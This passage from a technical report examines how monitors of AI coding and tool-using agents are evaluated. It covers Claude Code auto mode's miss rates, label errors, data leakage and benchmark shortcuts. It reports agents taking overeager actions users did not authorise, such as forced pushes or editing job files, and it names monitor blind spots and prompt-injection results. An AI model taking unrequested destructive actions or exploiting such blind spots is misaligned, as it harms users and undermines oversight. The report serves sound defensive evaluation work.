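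Many of the gaps involve ordinary requests that the agent handles carelessly. For example, the agent picks one of several search matches without asking, uses an outdated account number, or doesn't confirm that an action worked. In one case, a user wanted the agent to reply to an invoice and use the payment link from the same email. The agent replied in the right thread but took the link from a forwarded message that may have been malicious. Each step looks routine, so a monitor would have to compare the link with the user's request to detect the problem.

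Asking a model directly for unsafe tasks finds fewer of these gaps. When the two methods were compared on email tasks, 32% of the tasks generated directly were not covered by Agent-SafetyBench, one of the three benchmarks, compared with 56% of those generated from sequences of tool calls. Developers who generate unsafe cases with a single prompt will probably miss many of the subtler ones.

The uncovered share also depends on the agent. It reached 70% on health tasks when the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 7% and 13% across five Agent-SafetyBench environments when the agent ran on GPT-5. Replacing the judge model lowered the email figure from 56% to 46%. The audit is therefore more useful for finding kinds of cases that a benchmark lacks than for measuring how complete the benchmark is. The audit also tested agents rather than monitors, but a developer could record the failed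 runs and check how many a monitor catches.

### Eight tests of auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode, which several teams have tested on very different samples, shows how much the choice of sample matters. Auto mode lets read-only calls and file edits inside the project directory run immediately, and sends most other calls, such as shell commands and web requests, to its classifier. Anthropic exempts the edits because the user can review them through version control. A separate probe scans tool results for hidden instructions and warns the agent if it finds any.

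Anthropic ran or commissioned six of the eight tests in the table. The other two are independent. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code 128 system maintenance requests that left some doubt about what the user had authorised. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tool calls that AgentDojo's tasks do not need.

| Who ran the test | Sample | Unit and size | Result |
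|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Employees' ordinary work | 10,000 tool calls | 0.4% false positives |
| Anthropic | Overeager actions from real sessions | 52 actions | 17% missed |
| Anthropic | Generated attempts to send data outside | 1,000 attempts | 5.7% missed |
| Anthropic, through a research vendor | Dangerous commands planted in paid testers' sessions | 1,053 commands | 89% blocked; the testers blocked 13.6% |
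| Apollo Research, for Anthropic | Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding trajectories | Attacks; number not published | 12% missed, then 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier |
| Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic | 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten tries each | 720 attempts per model | None succeeded |
| Ji and colleagues | Requests with ambiguous authorisation | 253 actions that changed something, 142 of them unsafe | 81% missed; 20% false positives |
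| Sharma and colleagues | Calls built from AgentDojo tasks | Individual tool calls | 30% of unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm; 1.3% to 2.5% of permissible calls refused |

Chance explains some of the differences. A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means about nine misses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 11% from the planted commands and Apollo's first figure of 12% lie within that interval, but the 81% lies outside it.

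The interval allows for luck but not for the way Anthropic found the 52 actions. An action entered the set only if an employee refused it or a later review flagged it, so actions that nobody noticed are missing. If people and the classifier tend to overlook the same actions, the true miss rate is higher than 17%. Suppose half of all unsafe actions are conspicuous and the monitor misses 10% of them, while the other half are subtle and it misses 50%. The true miss rate is 30%. If people notice 90% of the conspicuous actions but only 20% of the subtle ones, the formula at the start of this section gives

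$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 17\%.$$

These shares are invented, but they show that a sample of real actions can still understate the miss rate by a lot. Anthropic also used this set when tuning the classifier's quick first check and choosing what the classifier reads, which may have lowered the 17% further.

### Obvious dangers and doubtful consent

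In most of the misses that Anthropic examined among the overeager actions, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to a forced push that overwrites the branch's history. Changing the classifier's prompt did not fix this without unacceptable drawbacks.

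That question hardly arises in the tests with generated data leaks, because users rarely ask an agent to send their passwords to a stranger. This probably explains much of the gap between 5.7% and 17%. The planted commands were also easy in this respect. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, so there was little reason to think the user wanted it.

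The planted commands do give a direct comparison with people, since the testers and auto mode judged the same ones. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits Anthropic's view that people stop reading. But they worked in an environment set up for the study, and might have been more careful with their own code. Anthropic does not give the number of distinct commands. If the vendor reused a small set, the 1,053 trials contain much less information about the classifier than 1,053 distinct commands would.

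Real overeager actions have a plausible link to the user's request, which an inserted attack may lack. That could explain why auto mode missed a smaller share of Apollo's attacks than of real overeager actions, even before Anthropic strengthened it. The share of Apollo's attacks it missed then fell from 12% to 7%, but these figures combine attacks that Anthropic had seen with attacks that Apollo had held back.

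### Actions that never reach the classifier

The prompt-injection test measured the whole system, and the agent itself resisted nearly every attack. When Trajectory Labs ran the same attacks with permission checks off, an average of 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, or about two of the 2,160 attempts on three models. The monitor therefore had almost nothing to stop, so a deployer cannot use the result to estimate how often the monitor misses an injected action.

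The zero is also less precise than you would expect from 720 attempts. If all 720 were independent, the true success rate would probably be below 0.4%. But if the ten tries of each scenario tend to come out the same way, there are really only 72 independent attempts, and the limit is about 4%. The attacks had also been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, later reported an attack found by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who said it worked 80% of the time.

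In the test by Ji and colleagues, many unsafe actions skipped the classifier. In one task, the user asked the agent to cancel their old job on a simulated computing cluster. When the agent could not find the usual cancellation command, it sometimes edited the file that listed the jobs. Auto mode allowed the edit without a check because the file was inside the project directory.

| | Unsafe actions | Missed | Safe actions | Wrongly blocked |
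|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 (0%) |
| Actions the classifier judged | 91 | 64 (70%) | 69 | 22 (32%) |
| All actions | 142 | 115 (81%) | 111 | 22 (20%) |

Both miss rates are correct. A deployer who wants to know what share of unsafe actions auto mode will let through needs the 81%, while a developer working on the classifier needs the 70%. If a published miss rate covers only the actions that reach the monitor, deployers also need to know what share of unsafe actions bypasses it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) reports that file operations inside the working directory still skipped the classifier in October 2026.

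The simulation made this route more dangerous than it often is in practice. On a real cluster, deleting a line from a local file does not cancel a job. This difference between the simulation and real systems matters most for projects whose files control live systems, such as code that defines a company's servers.

The 70% has a different explanation. Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets close together, often with names that differed by only a few characters. The agent learns who owns a job by listing the jobs, but the classifier never sees that list because Anthropic withholds tool results from it. Ji and colleagues stress that their figures aren't comparable with the 17%, because they built their test around cases near the limit of what the user had authorised.

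The safe actions were difficult for the same reason, so the false-positive rate rose from 0.4% to 20%. The rate was 9% for tasks involving a low-risk development system and 35% for tasks involving production. The agent also retried some blocked commands, and each retry counted as another false positive.

The result from Sharma and colleagues depends on a different definition of "unsafe". They label any call the task does not need as one to refuse, even if it is harmless. For example, if a user asks the agent to adjust a rent payment, they label checking the account balance as a call to refuse. Auto mode is meant to block dangerous actions, so allowing the balance check is not a miss by its own standard. Weighting reduces the problem, because an irreversible payment to a stranger counts 27 times as much as a harmless lookup.

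A narrower count from the same test is closer to a miss rate. Auto mode would have allowed every call the attack required in 74 (13%) of the 581 attacks built into AgentDojo. This count still leaves out some attacks, because Sharma and colleagues had to get the agent to propose each call before auto mode could judge it, and the sample excludes calls that the agent declined to make.

No single figure from these tests is auto mode's miss rate. If a developer reports the miss rate for each kind of unsafe action, deployers can estimate the overall rate for their own mix. Suppose a monitor misses 11% of blatantly dangerous actions and 70% of actions that slightly exceed an ambiguous request. If one unsafe action in ten is of the second kind, the monitor misses 17% of unsafe actions overall. If half are, it misses about 41%. Deployers rarely know their mix, but they can at least see how much the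 overall rate depends on it.

### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. Between May and June 2026, it took sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

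These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and flagging may work differently in the two modes. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and in each mode the pipeline flagged 63 sessions that contained serious unrequested harm. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though harm was equally common. This could happen if the pipeline also flags sessions in which auto mode blocked an alarming command. The bias could also be in the other direction. Readers can't check because Anthropic doesn't publish the number of sessions in each mode or the share that it flagged.

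Users also chose their mode at the time, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, so the comparison does not establish that auto mode halves the risk. It does show that serious unrequested harm still occurs in auto mode, and the flagged sessions are a good source of realistic test cases.

### When a label depends on what the user authorised

Calculating any of the error rates so far requires knowing which actions are unsafe. Whether an action is unsafe often depends on what the user authorised. Sharma and colleagues found this when they tried two ways of getting the agent to propose a call. Auto mode blocked some calls when they put the instruction in the system prompt, but allowed every call when they put it in the user's message, because the user then appeared to have asked for the call.

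Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists user authorisation among the questions that monitor developers still have to settle, particularly for tasks that run for hours or days. Another is when a monitor should intervene. If an agent writes a dangerous change in one step and publishes it ten steps later, labellers must decide which step to call unsafe, and a monitor that blocks the other step will appear wrong.

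In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) had two language models independently review 200 episodes in which an agent's code failed partway, after it had already changed some data, and the agent then tried again. The models judged whether the agent had taken a harmful action, meaning one that changed something in a way the task did not allow, such as ordering the same product twice. The two models agreed on 169 of the episodes (84.5%).

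Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.845 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} = 0.63$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 0.58 follows from the other two published figures. Trofimov and Novikov settled the disagreements by inspecting the database. One of them also labelled 60 of the 161 episodes in which the models had agreed on every label. This was done without seeing the models' labels, and the results matched in 59 episodes. This is good evidence for the labels on clear cases, but the check did not cover the disputed ones.

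### What wrong labels do to a score

A perfect monitor disagrees with the labels wherever the labels are wrong. If 5% of labels are wrong, it appears to err 5% of the time. For an imperfect monitor with a true error rate $r$, and label errors that occur independently at a rate $e$, the apparent error rate is

$$r(1-e) + (1-r)e.$$

A monitor that errs on 10% of cases would appear to err on 14% if 5% of the labels were wrong. Label errors can therefore make two good monitors look more alike than they are.

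Label errors distort the miss rate much more when unsafe cases are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 actions are unsafe and 5% of the labels in each group are wrong. Then 95 unsafe actions are labelled correctly, but 495 safe actions are also labelled "unsafe". A perfect monitor allows those 495, so it appears to miss 84% of the 590 actions labelled unsafe. Its apparent false-positive rate is only 0.05%. When developers label ordinary traffic, they should therefore check every "unsafe" label a second time before computing a miss rate. In this example, they would reread 590 actions rather than all 10,000.

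Many test sets label cases by source rather than individually. Every step of a recorded attack is labeled unsafe, and every step of ordinary work is labeled safe. But a seven-step attack may have only one harmful step, and a perfect monitor would then appear to miss the other six. Ordinary work can also contain a few unsafe actions, and correctly blocking one counts as a false alarm. If ten of the roughly 40 blocks in Anthropic's 10,000 calls were justified, the false-positive rate would be 0.3% rather than 0.4%.

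The rule that creates a test case can also supply its label. Sharma and colleagues label each call by how they constructed it, and AgentDojo's own checks confirm 27% of those labels. The checks are also flawed in five banking tasks, where they pass before the agent has done anything and so cannot confirm that any call is necessary.

In *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026), Apollo Research prefers tasks in which code can verify whether the harm occurred, but notes that such tasks are hard to produce in large numbers. Code can also check the wrong thing. Trofimov and Novikov at first labelled seven episodes harmless because a database comparison found no changes, but the agents had written to tables that the comparison did not cover.

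### Labels from a model judge

When code cannot determine a test case's label, developers often ask a language model to judge it. This is circular if the monitor under test is also a language model, because the monitor can score well by making the same mistakes as the judge. If the monitor is wrong on 10% of cases, and the judge makes the same mistake on half of those and is right on every other case, the monitor's measured error rate is only 5%.

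The risk is largest when the judge and the monitor come from the same family of models. In Apollo's study of severity scores, two Claude models had a rank correlation of 0.93 with each other, higher than any model's correlation with the reference labels. Different families can disagree widely. One agent was asked only to fix a bug and write tests but ran a full production pipeline. The models rated the severity from 2 to 7 out of 10, and the reference score was 8. Another agent saved a website token that is public by design. The reference score was 2, and the models' ratings ranged from 1 to 8.

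A judge can label test cases more easily when it has information that the monitor lacks. Apollo Research told its labelling models which failure it had inserted, and combined several models and rounds of review. It revised this process until the labels matched its researchers' judgment in 99 of 100 cases. Apollo still warns that a high score means a monitor agrees with the process, which may have its own biases.

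Ji and colleagues used Claude Opus to judge the decisions of a monitor that also runs on a Claude model, but they gave the judge the list of permitted targets, which made the two less likely to share mistakes. A person agreed with the judge on 44 of 50 actions, with a reported kappa of 0.82. If the only labels were safe and unsafe, agreement on 44 of 50 could give a kappa of at most about 0.76. The reported figure must therefore cover more categories, probably the four combinations of safe or unsafe and blocked or allowed. Since the log already records whether auto mode blocked an action, the difficult part is judging whether the action was safe, and agreement on that was somewhat weaker than 0.82 suggests.

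Cases on which annotators disagree are often those in which authorisation is doubtful, and doubtful authorisation caused most of the misses Anthropic examined. If developers drop these cases, both the labels and the monitor look better. Lim and Neo keep them and have the judge mark them as tough calls, so readers can separate them from the clear cases.

A developer can then report a range of miss rates. Suppose a monitor misses 10 of 100 clearly unsafe actions. Of another 25 actions that nobody can label with confidence, it allows 15 and blocks 10. Without the uncertain cases, the miss rate is 10%. If the monitor was right about all 25, the 10 it blocked were unsafe, and it missed 10 of 110 unsafe actions, or 9%. If it was wrong about all 25, the 15 it allowed were unsafe, and it missed 25 of 115, or 22%. A deployer who can tolerate 10% but not 22% needs a clearer rule about what users have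 authorised before the test can show whether the monitor is good enough.

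## Duplicates and leakage between development and test data

A test set with realistic cases and correct labels can still give too high a score if the monitor or its developers have already seen the cases. Leakage is any information about the test data that reaches the monitor or its developers before the final test. The simplest example is a test case that is also in the training set. More often, the training set contains a closely related case, and the monitor gets the test case right by recognising the similarity.

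Developers usually split their data at random, for instance training on 80% of the cases and testing on the other 20%. This works if each case was collected independently, because a test case then resembles the training cases no more than a future case would. But developers of agent benchmarks tend to write a few dozen scenarios and create many variants of each. A random split then puts variants of each scenario in both the training and test sets.

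### How cases come in families

Duplicates often enter when developers merge datasets. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeWebWorld, a benchmark of 34,000 decisions by web agents, with 3,235 training records derived from AgentDojo. TS-Bench also draws on AgentDojo, so a monitor trained on SafeWebWorld and tested on TS-Bench could be tested on tasks that were in its training data, even if neither benchmark has leakage between its own splits.

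Near-duplicates often come from templates. The public release of AgentHarm has 176 harmful cases, which Chen and colleagues count as 44 scenarios in four wordings each. The open-ended wording of the forged-passport task will be easy for a monitor trained on the detailed wording. Other related cases are harder to spot. *Agent-SafetyBench* (2024) used GPT-4o to write new test cases with existing ones as examples, so a new case can share its central trick with an older one without sharing a template or an identifier.

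Reruns are repeated attempts at one scenario. A language model's output varies between runs, so ten runs produce ten different logs, but all ten involve the same files, tools and temptation to misbehave.

Apart from copies, the most similar cases are steps from the same trajectory. The record of step 8 includes steps 1 to 7 as history, so splitting steps at random can put a training case inside a test case. Robotics and planning have the same problem. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) splits 20,000 rows of recorded data at random for one of its checks and warns that the result does not measure performance on new episodes.

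### How often a random split separates siblings

In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) ran an agent on 40 scenarios, about nine times each, and recorded 357 traces. They trained a monitor on 285 traces and tested it on the other 72. They kept the mix of task categories and of violations the same in both sets, but do not mention keeping all runs of a scenario in the same set.

Suppose the split was purely random. Take one test trace from a scenario with $k$ runs. Of the other 356 traces, 71 are in the test set, and the trace has no sibling in training only if all $k-1$ of its siblings are among those 71:

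$$P(\text{no sibling in training}) = \prod_{i=0}^{k-2} \frac{71-i}{356-i}$$

The chance that a test trace has no other run of its scenario in the training data is about two in a million for scenarios with nine runs and 0.15% for those with five, the smallest number in the study. With nine runs, a test trace would have six other runs of its scenario in training on average. Balancing the categories hardly changes this overlap, so the test measures how well the monitor handles new runs of known scenarios.

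The damage from duplicates depends on how much a monitor can memorise. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor stores only a small table for each of four task categories, giving the chance of a violation based on the data and tools the agent has used so far. It can't remember individual scenarios, but it can learn that some categories nearly always end in a violation. In the full data, all 100 research and communication traces ended in a violation, as did 80 of 100 in data handling, 4 of 90 in system administration and 2 of 67 in code debugging. Flagging every trace in the first two categories would catch 97% of violations and wrongly flag 12% of safe traces, close to the monitor's reported 94.7% and 11.8%. The monitor also warns 3.7 steps ahead on average, but its detection rate doesn't show that it would handle a new scenario whose outcome differs from the rest of its category.

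A split by scenario would hold out two of the ten scenarios in each category, or about 71 traces. Eight scenarios are a small sample, so it would be better to make five such splits, with each scenario in the test set once.

### How much leakage raises a score

Let $d$ be the share of test cases with a relative in the training data. Then

$$\text{measured score} = d \times s_{\text{familiar}} + (1-d) \times s_{\text{new}},$$

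where the two scores on the right are the monitor's scores on familiar and new cases. The formula is exact for recall if $d$ is the familiar share of the unsafe cases, and for the false-positive rate if $d$ is the familiar share of the safe ones. For F1 and AUC it is only a rough guide.

If a monitor catches 95% of familiar unsafe actions and 70% of new ones, and 40% of the unsafe test cases are familiar, its measured recall is $0.4 \times 95\% + 0.6 \times 70\% = 80\%$, ten points above its recall on new cases. When the familiar share $d$ is close to 1, as in a random split of the SAFETYDRIFT traces, the test provides almost no information about $s_{\text{new}}$, the score on new cases.

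Leakage can also reverse the ranking of two monitors. Suppose monitor A catches 98% of familiar unsafe actions and 65% of new ones, while monitor B catches 85% and 75%. If half the unsafe test cases are familiar, A scores 81.5% and B scores 80%. A buyer comparing these scores would choose A, even though its catch rate on new unsafe actions is 10 percentage points lower.

Some tests should include familiar cases. If an agent runs the same twenty maintenance jobs every night, most of its future actions will resemble cases in the training data, and a test made only of new jobs would understate the monitor's performance. The share $d$ of familiar cases in the test should match the share in deployment, but few developers know that share. Reporting the scores on familiar and new cases separately is safer, because deployers can then apply their own $d$.

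Evertz and colleagues measured the effect of exact copies by training a small model, CodeT5+, to find security flaws in code, using three public datasets. They then added part of the test set to the training data and trained again. Leaking 20% of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain grew almost linearly up to a full leak. The formula predicts linear growth, and the slope implies that F1 was about 0.4 to 0.55 higher on memorised cases than on new ones.

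Test cases that are related to development cases but aren't copies of them have a smaller effect on scores. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether an agent that has read an injected instruction will go on to obey it. The data were 240 attacked cases from AgentDojo's office workspace, and the agent obeyed in 141 of them. Sinha split the cases into five parts in two different ways, using each part once for testing. One split was random except that each part had the same share of unsafe cases. The other kept all cases with the same user task in the same part. The table gives the AUC for each split.

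| What the classifier reads | Method | Random parts | Grouped by user task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's internal activations | Logistic regression | .853 | .795 |
| The visible text | Logistic regression on weighted words | .855 | .780 |
| The visible text | Naive Bayes (word counts) | .793 | .673 |
| The model's internal activations | Nearest average | .763 | .747 |

The word-counting classifier's score drops the most when the parts are grouped by user task, probably because the wording of a user task identifies it. This classifier beats the nearest-average classifier with random parts but falls well behind it with grouped parts. Even the grouped scores may be too high. The 240 cases match the full pairing of 40 user tasks with six injection tasks, so when a classifier is tested on a new user task, the same injection task has usually appeared in the training data.

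Families also make a result look more certain than it is, even if none of them crosses the split. Sinha's 95% interval for the activation-based logistic regression, with random parts, runs from .799 to .897 if each case counts as independent. It widens to between .767 and .920 if whole user tasks are resampled together. *EMBGuard* (2026), which tests a guard for robots and other embodied agents, treats every step as an independent case. For families of $m$ cases whose outcomes have correlation $\rho$, the number of independent cases that $n$ cases are worth is roughly

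$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

The 525 unsafe steps in the AgentHarm part of TS-Bench come from interactions that average 7.29 steps. If a monitor's errors within an interaction have a correlation of 0.5, the 525 steps provide about as much information as 127 independent steps.

### Splitting by group

A group split keeps every family on one side. Hu and colleagues write the rule as

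$$\gamma_i = \gamma_j \Rightarrow \text{split}(i) = \text{split}(j),$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the group of case $i$. The work is in deciding what the groups are. A developer can build them in five steps, before any training or prompt writing begins.

1. Normalise the text of each case. Convert it to lower case, remove extra spaces, and replace names, dates, amounts and file paths with placeholders. "Pay Anna $40" and "Pay Omar $95" then become identical. The monitor still receives the original text.
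2. Hash the normalised text, which means computing a short fingerprint from it. Link all cases with the same fingerprint.
3. Link near-duplicates, such as cases that share most of their word sequences. Also link cases that share a scenario, a template or a source run, and link each generated case to the examples in the prompt that produced it.
4. Take connected components. If A is linked to B and B to C, all three form one group, even if A and C look different.
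5. Assign whole groups to development or test at random, placing the largest first so that the sizes and the mix of labels come out about right.

Jiao and Anderson (2026) followed a similar rule in *Agent Safety From Within*, where they pooled six benchmarks to train a monitor that reads a model's internal states. They kept all trajectories with the same scenario and user request on the same side of the split, and did the same with copies of a case that appeared in different benchmarks. They fixed the split before training and scored the test part once.

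Step 4 can join most of a dataset into one group through a chain of weak links. In AgentDojo, an extreme example, linking all workspace cases that share a user task or an injection task puts all 240 cases in a single group, so no split is possible. Grouping by user task alone, as Sinha did, leaves the same injection tasks on both sides of the split.

The developer can instead divide both lists. If the developer trains on 30 user tasks and four injection tasks and tests on the remaining ten and two, there are 120 training cases and 20 test cases. The other 100 cases each combine a training task with a test task, so the developer has to discard them. That is a large loss, but the 20 test cases contain no user task or injection task from the training set.

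The level of grouping also determines what the test can detect. Hu and colleagues grouped by source scenario and found no exact or semantic overlap between their training and test sets. Simple classifiers could still predict the labels from single words or from the template family, because scenarios in both sets followed the same construction patterns, which a group split does not remove.

### TS-Bench's similarity check

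Some developers split their data first and then check for overlap, as Mou and colleagues did for TS-Bench. They used a language model to turn each case's user request and tool descriptions into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. For each test case, they found the training case with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. They treated a similarity below 0.9 as no leakage, a stricter limit than the 1.0 they attribute to earlier work, and concluded that the split does not leak.

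Nearly all test cases pass the check. When only the user requests are compared, about 1.5% of the AgentDojo steps (18 of 1,220) have a similarity above 0.9. This is good evidence that the test set contains few copied requests, but the check can miss test cases that are related to the development data in other ways.

The embedding check compares the request and the tools but leaves out the agent's action and the history, which the monitor has to judge. An injected instruction arrives in a tool result, so it is part of the history. If a training case and a test case set in different professions contained the same injected sentence, their embeddings would differ because the requests and tools differ. The check would then miss the repeated sentence, which a monitor could learn to spot.

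The limit of 0.9 also has no fixed meaning, because similarity depends on the embedding model and on how much of the text is boilerplate. A developer can calibrate the limit with cases known to be related, such as the four wordings of each AgentHarm scenario. If a tenth of these related cases score below 0.9, the check will miss at least some groups of that kind. Chen and colleagues call semantic similarity an unreliable sign of whether two unsafe cases share an underlying weakness. An agent may fail on two requests about invoices for unrelated reasons, but fail on a request about invoices and one about medication for the same reason, such as picking the first search result.

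Mou and colleagues also compare the training set with itself and find much higher similarities, with an average of 0.994 for the nearest neighbour in one part. They take this as further evidence that the split is clean. But steps from one trajectory share a user request and a set of tools, so similarity within the training set would be high however the test set was made.

The test results suggest that TS-Guard still benefits from some similarity between the development and test data. Its lead over the next-best monitor is largest on Agent Security Bench, the only source used for both sets, though with different domains in each.

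| Test source | Also a training source? | F1 of TS-Guard | Best F1 of any other monitor | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench | Yes, other domains | .948 | .630 | .317 |
| AgentDojo | No | .862 | .723 | .139 |
| AgentHarm | No | .902 | .864 | .038 |

This does not prove that cases leaked. TS-Guard may have learned a real skill from the training domains, such as reading a tool's description for signs of harm, and the competing monitors had no chance to learn how this source was labelled. Either way, the .948 measures performance on a source the monitor was trained on. Estimating performance on other sources requires holding out the whole source from training.

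### Leakage without training

Test data can also reach a prompted monitor, through its developers or through the underlying model.

Leakage probably happens most often when a developer revises the monitor's prompt after reading cases it missed. If the test set contains cases related to a missed one, a sentence added to fix that case also fixes them, and the score rises by more than the monitor has improved on new work. Examples of correct decisions in the prompt have the same effect when the test set contains related cases. A prompted monitor therefore needs a group split as much as a trained one does, with the development cases treated as training data.

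Test data also leaks into development when the developer uses test scores to choose between versions of a monitor, even if they never read a case. Suppose 20 versions of a prompt each catch 80% of unsafe actions, and the test has 100 unsafe cases. Each version's measured recall will have a standard deviation of four percentage points due to chance. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average, although it is no better than the others. With 1,000 unsafe cases, it would score about 82%. Versions of one prompt tend to make the same mistakes, so the upward bias is usually smaller than this, but it remains. Choosing a threshold or an underlying model by test score causes the same bias.

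The underlying model may also have read the benchmark during pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses text mostly taken from the web. Evertz and colleagues checked 72 papers for leakage of all kinds and report finding it in 57% of them in one passage and 65% (47 papers) in another. In 27 of those 47, they rate leakage as only likely, for example because the test data was public before the cutoff date of the model's training data.

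Public data doesn't always leak in this way. Evertz and colleagues gave seven models the first half of each of 100 commit messages and 100 functions from a public dataset of security flaws. No model completed any of them, even approximately. This makes memorisation of that dataset unlikely, but a model can benefit from training on a benchmark without being able to reproduce it. Comparing a model's scores on cases published before and after its cut-off date tests for that benefit more directly. A higher score on the older cases suggests leakage, although the newer ones may be harder.

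Leakage can also come from how features are computed and from what the test inputs contain, and both are easy to overlook. Arp and colleagues often found that researchers had computed word weights or embeddings from the whole dataset before splitting it, so the test data influenced the features. Sinha's early results were too high because the text given to the classifiers included the tool call they were supposed to predict. No way of splitting the data would have prevented this, because the answer was in the test case. Removing the tool call, along with information about the attack, fixed the problem.

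Each route has a remedy, and most remedies cost data or time.

| Route | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Developers revise the prompt after reading test cases | Revise it on a separate development set, split by group, and score the final version once on the test set | Fewer test cases; developers can't study the test errors without retiring those cases |
| The prompt contains examples from the benchmark | Remove the examples' whole families from the test | A smaller test |
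| Developers choose the threshold, prompt or model by test score | Choose on a validation set, a third part of the data used only for such choices | Fewer cases for the other two parts, and noisier choices if the validation set is small |
| The model read the benchmark in pretraining | Write new scenarios after the model's cut-off date and keep them private | Weeks of writing and labelling, partly repeated once the cases become public |
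| Features depend on the whole dataset | Compute them from the training part only | Almost none |
| The input contains the answer | Log the exact text the monitor receives and inspect a sample | A few hours of reading |

Private test sets also become less reliable with repeated use. Andriushchenko and colleagues ask developers to use AgentHarm's public test cases only for a final evaluation, but nobody can enforce this. The benchmark's private cases offer better protection, as long as developers do not submit many versions and keep the one that scores best. A team with its own private set can limit this problem by recording every run and replacing the cases after a fixed number of runs. Teams that cannot produce new cases can at least publish how many versions they scored, so readers can judge how much of the best score may be luck.

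## Cues in a benchmark that give away the label

A group split does not remove patterns that appear throughout a benchmark. If the benchmark's developer opens every attack with the same phrase, a monitor can score well on held-out attacks by looking only for that phrase. The phrase is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the benchmark but is not what makes an action unsafe. Real attackers have no reason to use it, so the monitor may miss their attacks.

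Arp and colleagues found cues that can give away the label in several security datasets. In their Android malware test, only the harmless apps came from Google's store. The store's web address was therefore one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app. In a dataset of program snippets, 115 of the 116 memory buffers of size 32 appeared in code without security flaws. Removing duplicates would not fix either problem, because these patterns can exist even when every app and snippet is unique.

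### What a crude rule can predict

Demirkiran and Ernstberger audit agent benchmarks for shortcuts at three levels. They test whether a deliberately crude rule can predict the labels, whether a monitor's decisions correlate with the cue, and whether changing only the cue changes those decisions.

For the first level, they separate a cue $z$, such as a length or a tool name, from everything else in the case. A rule $r$ sees only the cue, and its score is

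$$S = \mathcal{M}\big(\{(r(z_i),\, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{n}\big),$$

where $y_i$ is the label of case $i$ and $\mathcal{M}$ is a measure such as AUC or F1.

One such cue is the length of the shell commands in LinuxArena. The public sample repeats many trajectories, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the exact repeats, leaving 576 trajectories, 176 of them attacks. Ranking these by mean command length, shortest first, separated attacks from honest work with an AUC of .910. A classifier using short runs of characters in the commands scored at least .900 in each of the ten environments after training on the other nine, so one odd environment does not explain this kind of pattern.

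The AgentDojo part of TS-Bench has a more visible cue. AgentDojo's attack templates wrap the injected text in INFORMATION tags, which then appear in the history that the monitor reads. The tags are present in all 352 unsafe steps and in 321 of the 868 safe ones, so a rule that blocks every step with the tags catches every unsafe step. A second rule blocks a step only if the tags are present and the current tool's name begins with one of 11 verbs, such as "send" or "delete". The table compares both rules with two monitors that Mou and colleagues tested on the same steps. Some of the counts are calculated from the published rates.

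| Rule or monitor | Unsafe steps caught (of 352) | Safe steps blocked (of 868) | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block everything | 352 | 868 | .448 | .500 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 352 | 540 | .566 | .689 |
| Block if the marker is present | 352 | 321 | .687 | .815 |
| Block if marker and verb are present | 342 | 159 | .802 | .894 |
| TS-Guard | 315 | 64 | .862 | .911 |

Blocking on the marker alone catches as many unsafe steps as GPT-4o, with 219 fewer false alarms. The rule with the verbs has a higher F1 than every monitor in Mou and colleagues' comparison except TS-Guard, a trained monitor, and it comes close to TS-Guard without using the user's request. Demirkiran and Ernstberger wrote the verb list after looking at the data, which probably raises the rule's score somewhat.

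Another crude rule uses only the tool's name. It gives each step the label, safe or unsafe, that most training steps with that tool had, and it gives tools absent from training the overall majority label. When each interaction is kept entirely in either the training set or the test set, this rule has an F1 of .901, higher than TS-Guard's. It works because 40 of the 51 tool names have the same label wherever they appear. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger instead held out one of AgentDojo's four domains at a time, F1 fell to .495, barely above the score for blocking everything.

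Only 211 of the 1,220 steps use a tool that also appears in another domain. The lookup labeled all the other steps safe and so missed the 209 unsafe ones among them. On the 211 steps, its F1 was .797. Labeling all of them unsafe would have scored .808, because 68% of them are unsafe, so what the lookup had learned about a tool in one domain did not help in the others.

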